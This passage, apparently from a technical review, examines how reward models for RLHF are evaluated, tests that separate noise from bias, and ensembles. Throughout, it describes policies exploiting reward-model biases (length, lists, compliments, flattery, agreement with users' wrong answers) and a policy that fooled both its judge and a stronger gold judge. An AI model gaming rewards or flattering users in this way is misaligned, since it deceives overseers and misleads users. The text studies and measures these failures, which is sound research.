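The experiment used nine well-known reward models to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the response it scored highest for each prompt became the chosen one in a preference pair. The copies then learned from these pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't score any new responses during training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, cast 12,190 votes on the trained copies and some untrained models.

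The best policy scored 1216 on the site's rating scale and the worst 1172, compared with 1178 for the untrained model. Five of the nine reward models improved the policy and four left it about where it started. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the nine, produced the lowest-rated policy. On the usual rating scale, a 44-point lead means winning about 56% of direct comparisons, so even the best and worst reward models produced fairly similar policies.

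PPE contains 12 measures of reward model quality, spread over 12 domains. They differed greatly in how well they predicted the votes:

| Measure | Relation to users' votes |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs labelled by people | The strongest, about 0.8 at best |
| Accuracy on pairs with one right and one wrong answer | Weaker, with maths the best single domain |
| How well the reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots matches people's ranking | Close to zero |

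The last measure probably failed because it averages over many responses per chatbot, while training depends on judgements about single responses. A reward model's lowest accuracy in any category predicted the votes better than its average accuracy across categories. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* suggests that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one domain.

The headline correlation was 0.77, but with only nine reward models, its 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.95. It is also one of the highest of the 74 correlations in the study, which compared five measures on each of five correctness tests and seven measures on each of seven categories of human preference. If 74 independent measures had no connection with the votes, the highest correlation among them would still be around 0.75 with nine models. The actual measures overlap heavily, so chance inflates the top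 correlations less than this, but a new set of reward models would probably still give a lower figure.

The same caution applies to *RewardBench*, whose scores correlated negatively with the votes. With nine models, any correlation between about −0.67 and 0.67 could reasonably be due to chance. The experimenters had also picked reward models that did well on *RewardBench*, which narrowed the range of scores.

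Using DPO limits what the experiment can show about overoptimisation. The reward model scored only responses from the untrained policy, so the policy could not learn to earn more reward by repeating a trigger. Measures of how a reward model behaves under strong selection predicted little here, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* notes that they may matter more for methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation.

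### Decent reward models that train equally good policies

In the largest test, Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on *RewardBench 2*, then used each to pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven benchmarks of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between *RewardBench 2* scores and best-of-16 performance was 0.87. If the reward models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.82 to 0.91. The actual interval is wider because many of the models share base models and training data, but the relationship is clearly strong.

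The result depends on the policy that wrote the responses. Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model, after trying stronger ones. The stronger models got more of their 16 responses right, so the reward models' choices made less difference and the results were less informative.

The benchmark was much less useful for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models, including three deliberately poor ones trained on flipped preferences. The untrained policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The results fall into four groups:

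| Reward models | Number | *RewardBench 2* score | Policy's score after PPO | Score with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from a Tulu model, trained on matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
| Built from a Tulu model, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |
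| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was the best of the 17 in best-of-16, but in PPO the policy gained only 0.4 points with it. With a matched reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark, the gain was 6.1 points.

The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result can be positive or negative, depending on which reward models are included. Calculated from Malik and colleagues' results, it is 0.72 for all 17 reward models, but it is positive only because three of them are very bad. Without those three it is −0.72, a strongly negative figure that comes from five unmatched models with high benchmark scores. For the remaining nine models, which are matched, it is −0.26. Those nine span almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies they trained scored within 1.2 points of each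 other, so there is almost no difference in PPO results to predict.

Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other accuracy benchmarks, including the original *RewardBench*, RM-Bench and PPE. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own policy's base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

It is unclear why a shared origin matters so much. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both made from the same base model, so they differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly prefer responses from the language model they were built from. This systematic error might lead a Llama-based reward model to make a Tulu policy respond more like Llama, but nobody has shown that this explains the poor results. The comparison also includes only three Llama-based reward models.

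The near-equal scores of the nine matched models may hide some overoptimisation, because Malik and colleagues reported the best policy checkpoint from training with each reward model. If a policy improved and then got worse, they would have recorded its peak.

Accuracy measured before training can also go out of date as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. A more basic objection, from *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), is that accuracy and similar measures count every departure from the true reward as harmful, although different errors affect training in different ways.

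### Improvement without a good reward

All these studies judge a reward model by the policy it trains, which is an imperfect measure. For example, users' votes on the policy's responses can share a bias with the reward model. After *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* adjusted the votes for response style, accuracy on human preferences predicted them slightly less well, while accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones predicted them as well as before. Part of the original correlation between human-preference accuracy and votes may therefore reflect a taste in style shared by voters and reward models.

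Test scores have a different problem, because they can rise even if the reward contains no information. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the experimenters gave random rewards to OLMo 2, an open language model whose developers have released versions from throughout its training. They compared a version from the end of the main training stage with one from slightly later, after some training on more task-focused text. Both learned from identical sets of responses to synthetic arithmetic problems, with identical random rewards. Each row below covers 16 runs:

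| Source of the responses | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Highest final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The best runs made very large gains but are not typical. In the second row, the run that reached 80.0% gained 66.5 points, which is nearly all of the 72 points that the 16 runs gained together. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. Improvement was more widespread in the last row, where the average gain without the best run is still 11.7 points.

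Researchers disagree about the cause. Mao and colleagues discuss several explanations:

- **Contamination.** Training may help the model recall answers to test questions it has already seen. This may apply to some public tests, but it can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards also helped on newly generated problems.
- **Clipping.** Shao and colleagues conjecture that clipping in GRPO favours behaviour that the model already considers likely, which helps if that behaviour is usually right. Chen and colleagues argue that this bias doesn't explain the gains.
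- **Current accuracy.** Chen and colleagues point out that a more accurate model produces fewer wrong responses for a random reward to reinforce. But the two OLMo versions improved by different amounts when they learned from the same responses and rewards, so something about the model being trained must matter too.
- **Dormant ability.** Mao and colleagues' own view is that the model already has skills it doesn't reliably use, and that random updates sometimes make them easier to use.

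The last explanation has some support from an experiment in which Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random text. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every run.

Chance probably contributes as well. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5. If random rewards push different runs in different directions, the average will tend to rise even when nothing favours improvement.

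A developer who sees a policy improve therefore needs a comparison run before crediting the reward model. Malik and colleagues' three poor reward models partly provide this comparison. Policies trained with two of them scored 54.2 and 38.0, compared with 54.1 before training, so the gain of about six points in the matched group required a reasonably good reward.

A policy may fail to improve even with a perfect reward. Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo versions that both started at 3.5% accuracy and rewarded them only for correct answers. In their best runs, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%.

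## Tests that tell noise from bias in a reward model

Five tests can separate part of a reward model's random error (noise) from its systematic error (bias). An invented case shows what each of them finds. A company's reward model scores answers to customers' questions, and the true reward of the answers to any one question has a standard deviation of 1. The scores contain four errors that the developers don't know about:

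| Error | Size | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter | Standard deviation of 0.5 | Chance, different in every training run |
| Bonus for a bullet list | +0.3 | A quirk of this training run |
| Bonus for length | +0.4 per 100 words | Annotators who favoured long answers |
| Bonus for an opening compliment | +0.5 | Annotators who liked compliments, as do the people who will check the reward model |

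Half of the answers contain a list, a tenth open with a compliment, and answer length has a standard deviation of 100 words. These properties are unrelated to each other and to the true reward.

### Test 1: rescore or retrain

Rescoring the same responses reveals noise only in judges whose verdicts vary between runs. Ordinary reward models and test suites return the same result each time, even when it is wrong, so this check makes them look perfectly reliable.

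To learn more, the developer trains several reward models, each with a new seed and a separate part of the labels, and has all of them score the same responses. Separate labels matter because models that share labels can all learn the same random labelling mistakes. Before comparing the scores, the developer puts them on one scale and subtracts each model's average score for the prompt.

Write the score of model $k$ as $r_k = r^* + b + d_k$, where $b$ is the error that all the models share and $d_k$ is the error peculiar to model $k$. If the parts are independent,

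$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_1, r_2) = \mathrm{Var}(r^*) + \mathrm{Var}(b), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(r_1) - \mathrm{Cov}(r_1, r_2) = \mathrm{Var}(d_1)$$

When several reward models are trained on labels from the same annotators, noise shows up in the differences between their scores. A bias that comes from the annotators persists in every model, so it shows up in the part of the scores that the models share, along with the true reward.

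In the example, the disagreement has a variance of 0.27, with 0.25 from the scatter and 0.02 from the list bonus, which averages zero across runs. The covariance is 1.18, of which only 0.18 is bias, but the developer can't separate the bias from the rest without knowing the true reward. The test also counts the list bonus as noise, although a policy that trains against this particular reward model can earn 0.3 points with every list.

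The closest published comparison, in *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), changes more than the seed. It examines three Skywork reward models that share a training pipeline but start from different language models. All three sometimes preferred an answer because it repeated a user's mistake, but how often they did so depended on the base model, with one doing it nearly twice as often as another.

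### Test 2: change one attribute

In one test, the developer takes a few hundred responses, copies each one with a single property changed, and scores both versions. The 95% interval for the average change in score extends $1.96\,s_d/\sqrt{n}$ to each side, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the score changes over $n$ responses.

After an edit, noise raises some scores and lowers others, so the average change should be close to zero, whereas bias shifts the average. The spread of the changes can also show how large the noise is. If the edit redraws the random part of each score, the changes have standard deviation $s_d = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random part.

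In the example, adding 100 words of padding to 200 answers raises the score by 0.40 ± 0.10. The increases have a spread of 0.71, and dividing this by $\sqrt 2$ recovers the scatter of 0.5. The list bonus also appears, at 0.3. A compliment adds 0.5, so the developer asks the checkers whether answers with compliments are better. The checkers rate them better by about the same amount, and the developer concludes that the reward model is right.

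The test misses bias toward any attribute that nobody thinks to change. Opposite effects can also cancel out in the average. If padding raises the score by 0.5 points on half of the questions and lowers it by 0.5 on the others, the average change is zero, and the only sign of these effects is that the spread of the changes is 0.87 instead of 0.71.

### Edits that change too much

Language models usually do the editing, and they tend to change more than the intended attribute. *RATE* (2024) tells the editor to make a response longer "but change *nothing* else", then has it rewrite the result to be short again and compares the two rewrites. Suppose the added length is worth 0.4 points, and the editor also corrects typing errors, which adds 0.2. Comparing the longer version with the original gives an effect of 0.6, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct 0.4. In the *RATE* experiments,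 the extra rewrite changed the estimated effects. The method helps only to the extent that both rewrites make the same unintended changes, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats all such edits as approximations.

Removing an attribute seems harder than adding one. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had two language models grade rewrites from 1 to 10. Rewrites made with direct instructions scored about 9.4 for adding an attribute but only 8.0 to 8.4 for removing one. The paper's method, which guides the editor with evidence, scored above 9 for both.

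### Length, flattery and hedging in current reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewrites by GPT-4o to test length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They made 100 pairs for each property, and three people judged each pair. All four reward models in the study were trained on the same Skywork preference data.

The reward models preferred the version with more structure, such as a list, 89.5% of the time. People liked the lists too, so the models disagreed with the majority of the human judges on only about 15% of these pairs, and the 89.5% rate alone would overstate the bias. The models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from 50% because the confidence interval with 100 pairs is almost ±10 points. They disagreed with the majority on more than half of the jargon pairs and more than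 half of the vagueness pairs. Noise alone can't explain a disagreement rate well above 50%, since random scores would match the majority half the time.

The study traces part of the problem to the training data. In pairs where only one response had a list, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these as human choices, although another reward model supplied most of the labels in the dataset's first version.

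Fein and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they didn't need human judges. They tested five reward models, including the Skywork model that led *RewardBench 2* at the time. To test for length bias, they took school maths problems and compared a wrong solution of about 184 words with two right ones, a concise version of 171 words and a padded version of 477. If length made no difference, a reward model would prefer the right solution equally often whether it was concise or padded. All five showed a significant gap, but in different directions. An older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, picked the right solution no more often than chance when it was concise, but much more often when it was padded. Several newer models did worse with the padded version, sometimes preferring a wrong answer because it was shorter. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the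 old bias towards long answers went too far.

Hedging also lowers scores. When the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy in ranking it above a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. A designer may well want a hedged right answer to score below a plain right answer, but not below a wrong one.

To test for agreement with users, Fein and colleagues first kept only the questions on which a reward model gave the right answer its highest score. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message:

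| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |

The last column helps to separate bias from noise. The AllenAI model almost never switched away from a right answer that the user supported, so its 58.3% must come mostly from bias towards the user's suggestion. The DeBERTa model switched away from the right answer 39.8% of the time even when the user suggested it. Its preferences apparently change with almost any change to the prompt, so part of its 63.3% may be noise. Adding a neutral sentence to the prompt would be a better control, since a right suggestion also pushes the model towards the right answer.

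Developers can repeat the edit test after training. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on a policy trained against a process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning. When the experimenters rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. That part of the gain depended on wording, unless the rephrasing damaged the reasoning.

### Rewrites whose verdict is known in advance

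Some edits to a reference answer have a known correct verdict, so nobody has to judge the result. For example, a verifier should accept a rewrite that is mathematically identical to the reference answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), the audit of maths verifiers mentioned earlier, applied 43 transformations in 14 categories to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers. Some of the transformations deliberately change the answer's meaning, so accepting the result is a certain false positive.

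| Verifier | Equivalent answers accepted | No verdict returned | Largest category of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 0% | Spaces and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Cascade of string, numerical and symbolic checks | 87.3% | 12.7% | Unreduced forms (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 0% | Spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 0% | Spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |

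The default version of Math-Verify rejected 37.2% of the answers with altered spacing or punctuation but none of those with unreduced fractions. A full stop at the end could be enough for a rejection. Random error would produce similar failure rates in every category, so this difference suggests bias.

The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer, but it crashed or timed out on one in eight of them. Xin reports these cases separately because they need a different fix. The difference may not affect the policy, since training code that gives a crash zero reward treats it as a rejection.

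The cascade also accepted 16.0% of the answers that were wrong by exactly one. Sorting these answers by size reveals a bias that could otherwise pass for noise. The cascade accepted none of them when the reference was below 10,000 and all of them when it was 10,000 or more, because its tolerance is 0.01%, and one is exactly 0.01% of 10,000.

Xin counts failures only in formats that a verifier is said to handle, so the four acceptance rates cover somewhat different sets of answers. The rates also don't predict how often a verifier will err in training, because policies don't produce the 43 transformations equally often.

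### Test 3: regress the errors

The edit test needs new text for each property, whereas a regression can examine many properties of existing responses at once. The developer has people rate a sample of responses, subtracts each rating $g$ from the reward model's score $r$, and fits

$$r_i - g_i = a_{\text{prompt}} + \beta_1 \cdot \text{length}_i + \beta_2 \cdot \text{list}_i + \beta_3 \cdot \text{compliment}_i + \gamma_{\text{author}} + u_i$$

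The term $a$ removes each prompt's arbitrary constant, and $\gamma$ adjusts for the language model that wrote the response. Topic enters through its interactions with the other properties, such as a length bonus that applies only to medical questions. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* has simple measures of style that fit in such a regression, including the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers.

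If the errors are only noise, the coefficients should all be near zero, so one that isn't suggests bias. But with 20 properties, on average one will look significant at the 5% level by chance, so a surprising coefficient needs to be checked on a second sample.

Suppose the company rates 1,000 answers to 100 questions, and the ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The regression gives 0.40 ± 0.05 for each additional 100 words and 0.30 ± 0.09 for a list. It gives 0.00 ± 0.15 for a compliment, because the raters add the same bonus as the reward model and the subtraction removes it.

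Subtracting the rating from the score works better than the more common method of regressing the score on the rating and the other properties. Suppose a reward model has no length bonus, and longer answers are better on the task. Suppose also that length and true reward each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and that half of the variance in the ratings is noise. The common method then gives a false length bonus of 0.29, because the noisy rating only partly controls for true reward, and length predicts some of what remains. Regressing the difference between score and rating on length gives zero. But the scores and ratings must be on the same scale. If the scores were only half as spread out as the true reward, subtraction would produce a false length penalty of 0.25.

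Correlations are even harder to interpret without any ratings. On *RewardBench 2*, Fein and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between score and length for the Skywork Llama model, one of the models that penalise padding when the content stays the same. The longer responses may be better, or they may answer prompts on which this model gives higher scores.

The same doubt applies to their evidence on author models. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, they measured how typical the text is of language model $m$ compared with other language models:

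$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

Here $s_m$ is the log-probability per byte that $m$ assigns to the response. Across 4,800 responses and ten language models, the correlation between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and was between 0.2 and 0.4 for individual language models. Fein and colleagues conclude that familiar styles contaminate the rewards. However, they correlated the measure with the rewards, not with errors in them, so a language model whose typical responses are better would produce the same result.

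Ratings and labels contain patterns of their own. *UNMASK* (2026) searched *RewardBench 2* for surface features that predict which response the label favours. In the Safety domain, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, which is reasonable because refusing is usually right there. In Ties, length had an odds ratio of 2.0, meaning that the feature doubles the odds that a response is the chosen one. For precise instruction following, the search found no predictive features among 95 candidates. *UNMASK* notes that there may be no surface pattern, or that the search may have been unable to express it. A regression on a reward model's errors can also miss patterns that its features can't express.

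### Test 4: relabel the winners of best-of-n

This test measures how the reward model's errors affect answer quality under optimisation pressure. The policy writes 256 answers to each question, and the developer selects the answer with the highest reward model score from the first 4, then from the first 16, the first 64 and all 256. People rate the selected answers without seeing the scores, and the developer plots the average rating against the number of answers in each group.

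With normal random error, the curve keeps rising but flattens. A fall, like the one Gao and colleagues saw with a gold model, points to systematic error or to random error with a heavy tail. Reading the winning answers helps to tell these apart. If most of them share a property that is rare in ordinary answers, that property is probably a trigger, whereas answers that win because of heavy-tailed noise have nothing in common. The curve can also dip if the noise is much larger for mediocre answers.

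Detecting a drop in quality takes many ratings. If the ratings of winners have a standard deviation of 1.2, about 250 questions are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of 0.3 between two values of n.

In the example, the curve doesn't fall at all:

| n | Rise in score | Gain in true reward | Gain if scatter were the only error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.24 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 2.13 | 1.46 | 1.58 |
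| 64 | 2.83 | 1.94 | 2.10 |
| 256 | 3.41 | 2.34 | 2.53 |

A bonus for a normally distributed property unrelated to quality affects best-of-n exactly as extra noise would. A flattening curve is therefore consistent with normal noise but doesn't rule out bias. The winners' properties are better evidence. At n = 256, the winners are about 94 words longer than the average answer, and a quarter of them open with a compliment, up from a tenth.

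A developer can check for such shifts before paying for any ratings. Fein and colleagues generated 64 candidates for each of 512 prompts and measured the correlation between score and length among candidates for the same prompt. The absolute value of the correlation averaged 0.10 across their five reward models, compared with 0.33 in the invented case.

The test also misses rare triggers. A trigger that occurs in 1 of 10,000 answers appears in only 2.5% of samples of 256 answers. Since the untrained policy writes all the answers, the test can't show what reinforcement learning would later teach the policy to write.

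### Test 5: track the error rates during training

Because the policy's responses change during training, the developer samples them at regular intervals, gets a trusted verdict on each, and computes the verifier's false positive and false negative rates. Both rates stay constant if the verifier's errors are random, but they can change if the errors are systematic, because the policy can learn to trigger or avoid those errors.

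Egashira and colleagues did this at every training step with the 256 responses the policy had just produced, so they didn't have to generate extra ones. As the policy improves, a sample of that size contains fewer wrong responses and measures the false positive rate less precisely. At 20% accuracy it contains about 205 wrong responses, and a false positive rate of 10% has an interval of ±4 points. At 90% accuracy it contains about 26, and the interval widens to ±12 points, so the developer has to pool responses from several steps.

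The clearest example of a changing error rate comes from outside reinforcement learning. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve 2,347 maths problems and judge each other's solutions without an answer key. As mentioned earlier, one verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 17% of those from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B. Its false positive rate was therefore 32% on the weaker model's answers and 83% on the stronger model's. Youden's index $J$ can't exceed the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejects, so its upper limit fell from 0.68 to 0.17.

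Harder problems are unlikely to explain this, because the comparison used only problems on which every model gave at least one wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models make more surface-level errors, such as contradicting themselves, which a verifier detects easily. A stronger model may miss a case early and then reason consistently from the mistake.

A policy may become harder to check in the same way as it improves during training, but comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-32B doesn't show this, because they are separate models and not stages of one training run. Gupta and Joshi, who cite the result, say that nobody has measured the effect directly in reinforcement learning. They report a related change in training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. The share of newly credited criteria that the response didn't actually meet rose from 39% to 65% under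 a weak medical judge, but showed no such trend under a strong judge.

A verifier's error rate can change even when the policy isn't exploiting the verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhou and colleagues' data, verifiers rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter. Suppose a policy's right answers come only from these two groups, and the share from the hardest grows from 10% to 40% as the policy improves. The false negative rate then rises from about 5% to 20%, even though the rate within each group stays the same. Computing the rate separately for each level of difficulty avoids mistaking this rise for exploitation.

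A constant error rate doesn't prove that errors are random either. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the tests make systematic errors, yet the share of false positives didn't grow during training. Breaking the errors down by task revealed the pattern before training began. The study sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed stricter ones. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives later rewarded on each task. If errors were unrelated to the task, the correlation would have been near zero.

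When a reward model gives numerical scores, its error rates can change during training even if its error is purely random. Suppose the random error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the developer counts a response as accepted if its score is above 1 and as right if its true reward is above 1. If training raises the average true reward from 0 to 1, the false positive rate rises from 7% to 15%, because more of the wrong responses lie just below the threshold. A better test is to track the average of score minus rating on a fixed set of prompts, because random error doesn't change that average.

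In the example, training lengthens the average answer from 250 to 450 words and puts a list and a compliment in every answer. The average error rises by 1.40, but the developer can measure only 0.95 of that, of which 0.80 comes from length and 0.15 from lists. The developer can't measure the other 0.45, which comes from compliments, because the raters enjoy compliments too.

### Errors that the checkers share

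None of these tests can detect a bias that the reward model shares with the people who check it. Retraining reproduces the bias, and the checkers mistake it for quality.

Flattery may already be such a case. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, the reward models preferred flattering responses about as often as people did. The reward models therefore have little bias towards flattery relative to those people, but a designer who wants users to be told when they are wrong would say that both have too much. The checker can also be a language model. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that learned to get high scores from the judge it trained against, and its outputs also got undeservedly high scores from the stronger "gold" judge meant to measure the true reward.

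| Test | What noise predicts | What bias predicts | What the test misses | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Retrain with new seeds and labels | Models disagree | Error persists across models | Can't separate shared bias from true quality, and counts one run's quirks as noise | Finds the scatter, counts the list bonus as noise |
| 2. Change one attribute | Average score change near zero | Average change differs from zero | Attributes nobody tries, and opposite effects that cancel | Finds length and lists; checkers approve the compliment bonus |
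| 3. Regress errors on properties | Coefficients near zero | Some coefficients differ from zero | Properties nobody lists, and patterns in the ratings | Finds length and lists, gives zero for compliments |
| 4. Relabel best-of-n winners | Curve rises and flattens if the noise is normal | Curve may fall | Mild biases, rare triggers and behaviour learned in training | Curve flattens, but the winners are longer |
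| 5. Track error rates, or average error for scores | Constant | Can rise or fall | Biases the policy doesn't exploit; changes in difficulty can mislead | Average error rises by 0.95; the real rise is 1.40 |

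## Which remedies reduce which kind of error

Averaging several judges or reward models reduces the errors that differ between them but not the errors they share. To remove a shared bias, a developer needs a measurement of it, different training data or a source of trusted verdicts. KL penalties and early stopping limit how far a policy can exploit errors without correcting any of them.

### What averaging removes

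Suppose $k$ judges score the same responses. Each judge's errors have a variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $c$. The variance of their average error $\bar e$ adds up $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, then divides by $k^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\,c\,\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\Big(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\Big)$$

Adding judges shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below $c\sigma^2$. Dividing $\sigma^2$ by the variance of the average gives the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance. This effective number is $k/(1+(k-1)c)$, and it can't exceed $1/c$.

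Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges carry about two effective votes, which implies a $c$ of about 0.44. The finding comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine language models from seven families judged 1,000 *RewardBench* pairs. The measured correlation was also 0.44. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it was 0.39. At a correlation of 0.39, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6 independent ones.

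The *RewardBench* panel's majority vote was right on 92.7% of pairs, while its best single judge was right on 95.5%. In a simulation with the same error rates but independent errors, the panel reached 99.5%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps between real and simulated accuracy, apart from one unstable method that closed 21% on *RewardBench* but did worse than majority voting on another dataset. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either, since the three most strongly correlated pairs on MNLI each combined judges from different companies.

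Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels on the same 400 pairs from *RewardBench 2*:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The same three plus three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
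| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The effective number of votes measures the judges' independence, not their accuracy. Three strong judges with an effective number of 1.4 outperformed eleven judges of mixed strength with an effective number of 3.8. On a set of safety questions, where the strong judges had less of an advantage, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the strong panel 68.0%.

The customer-service reward model from the previous section has a similar correlation. Its errors have a variance of 0.27 from parts that differ between training runs and 0.18 from parts that all runs share, so two retrained copies have an error correlation of 0.18/0.45, or 0.40. In best-of-256, the remedies would have these effects:

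| Score used for selection | Gain in true reward | Extra length of the winners |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 2.34 | 94 words |
| Average of five | 2.54 | 102 words |
| One reward model, length bonus subtracted | 2.48 | None |
| Average of five, length bonus subtracted | 2.72 | None |

Averaging improves the selected answers but also makes them longer, because with less noise in the score, the length bonus has more influence on which answers are selected.

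### Ensembles of reward models

A group of reward models that score responses together is called an ensemble. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trained five reward models on identical data with different seeds, and compared three ways of combining their scores. An invented example shows how the three rules differ:

| Response | The five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
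|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 from each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad, overrated by one member | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Bad, overrated by all | 5 from each | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Taking the mean of the members' scores ranks the bad response that one member overrates above the ordinary one. The two cautious rules avoid this error, but all three rules fail when every member makes the same mistake.

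A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, 25% of which were wrong in one version of the experiment. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never fell when the ensemble used the cautious rules, but it did fall when the ensemble averaged its rewards and the labels were noisy. In PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01, without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent it, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

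This set-up favours ensembles, because labels from the gold model contain no bias by the experiment's own standard. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference labels for two of their three tasks and were less optimistic about ensembles. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch with different seeds, then turned each into five reward models. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ones whose members differed only in the final training. They also had to pull each pair's scores towards a sum of zero. Otherwise each reward model can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt, which makes the lowest of five scores meaningless.

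On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-64 selection with a single large reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and to 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. Separate pretraining also made overoptimisation rarer in PPO. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same labels as the reward models being tested, and scoring with an independent language model judge showed more overoptimisation.

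Some errors survived even with separate pretraining:

- Answers to general requests turned into lists. About 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, compared with roughly half of the trained policy's.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and dropped numbers.

The annotators preferred slightly longer summaries, so the labels may explain the growth in length, but they don't explain the lists, which were equally common among chosen and rejected responses. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong way once a policy's responses no longer resemble the training data, which makes their agreement look like certainty.

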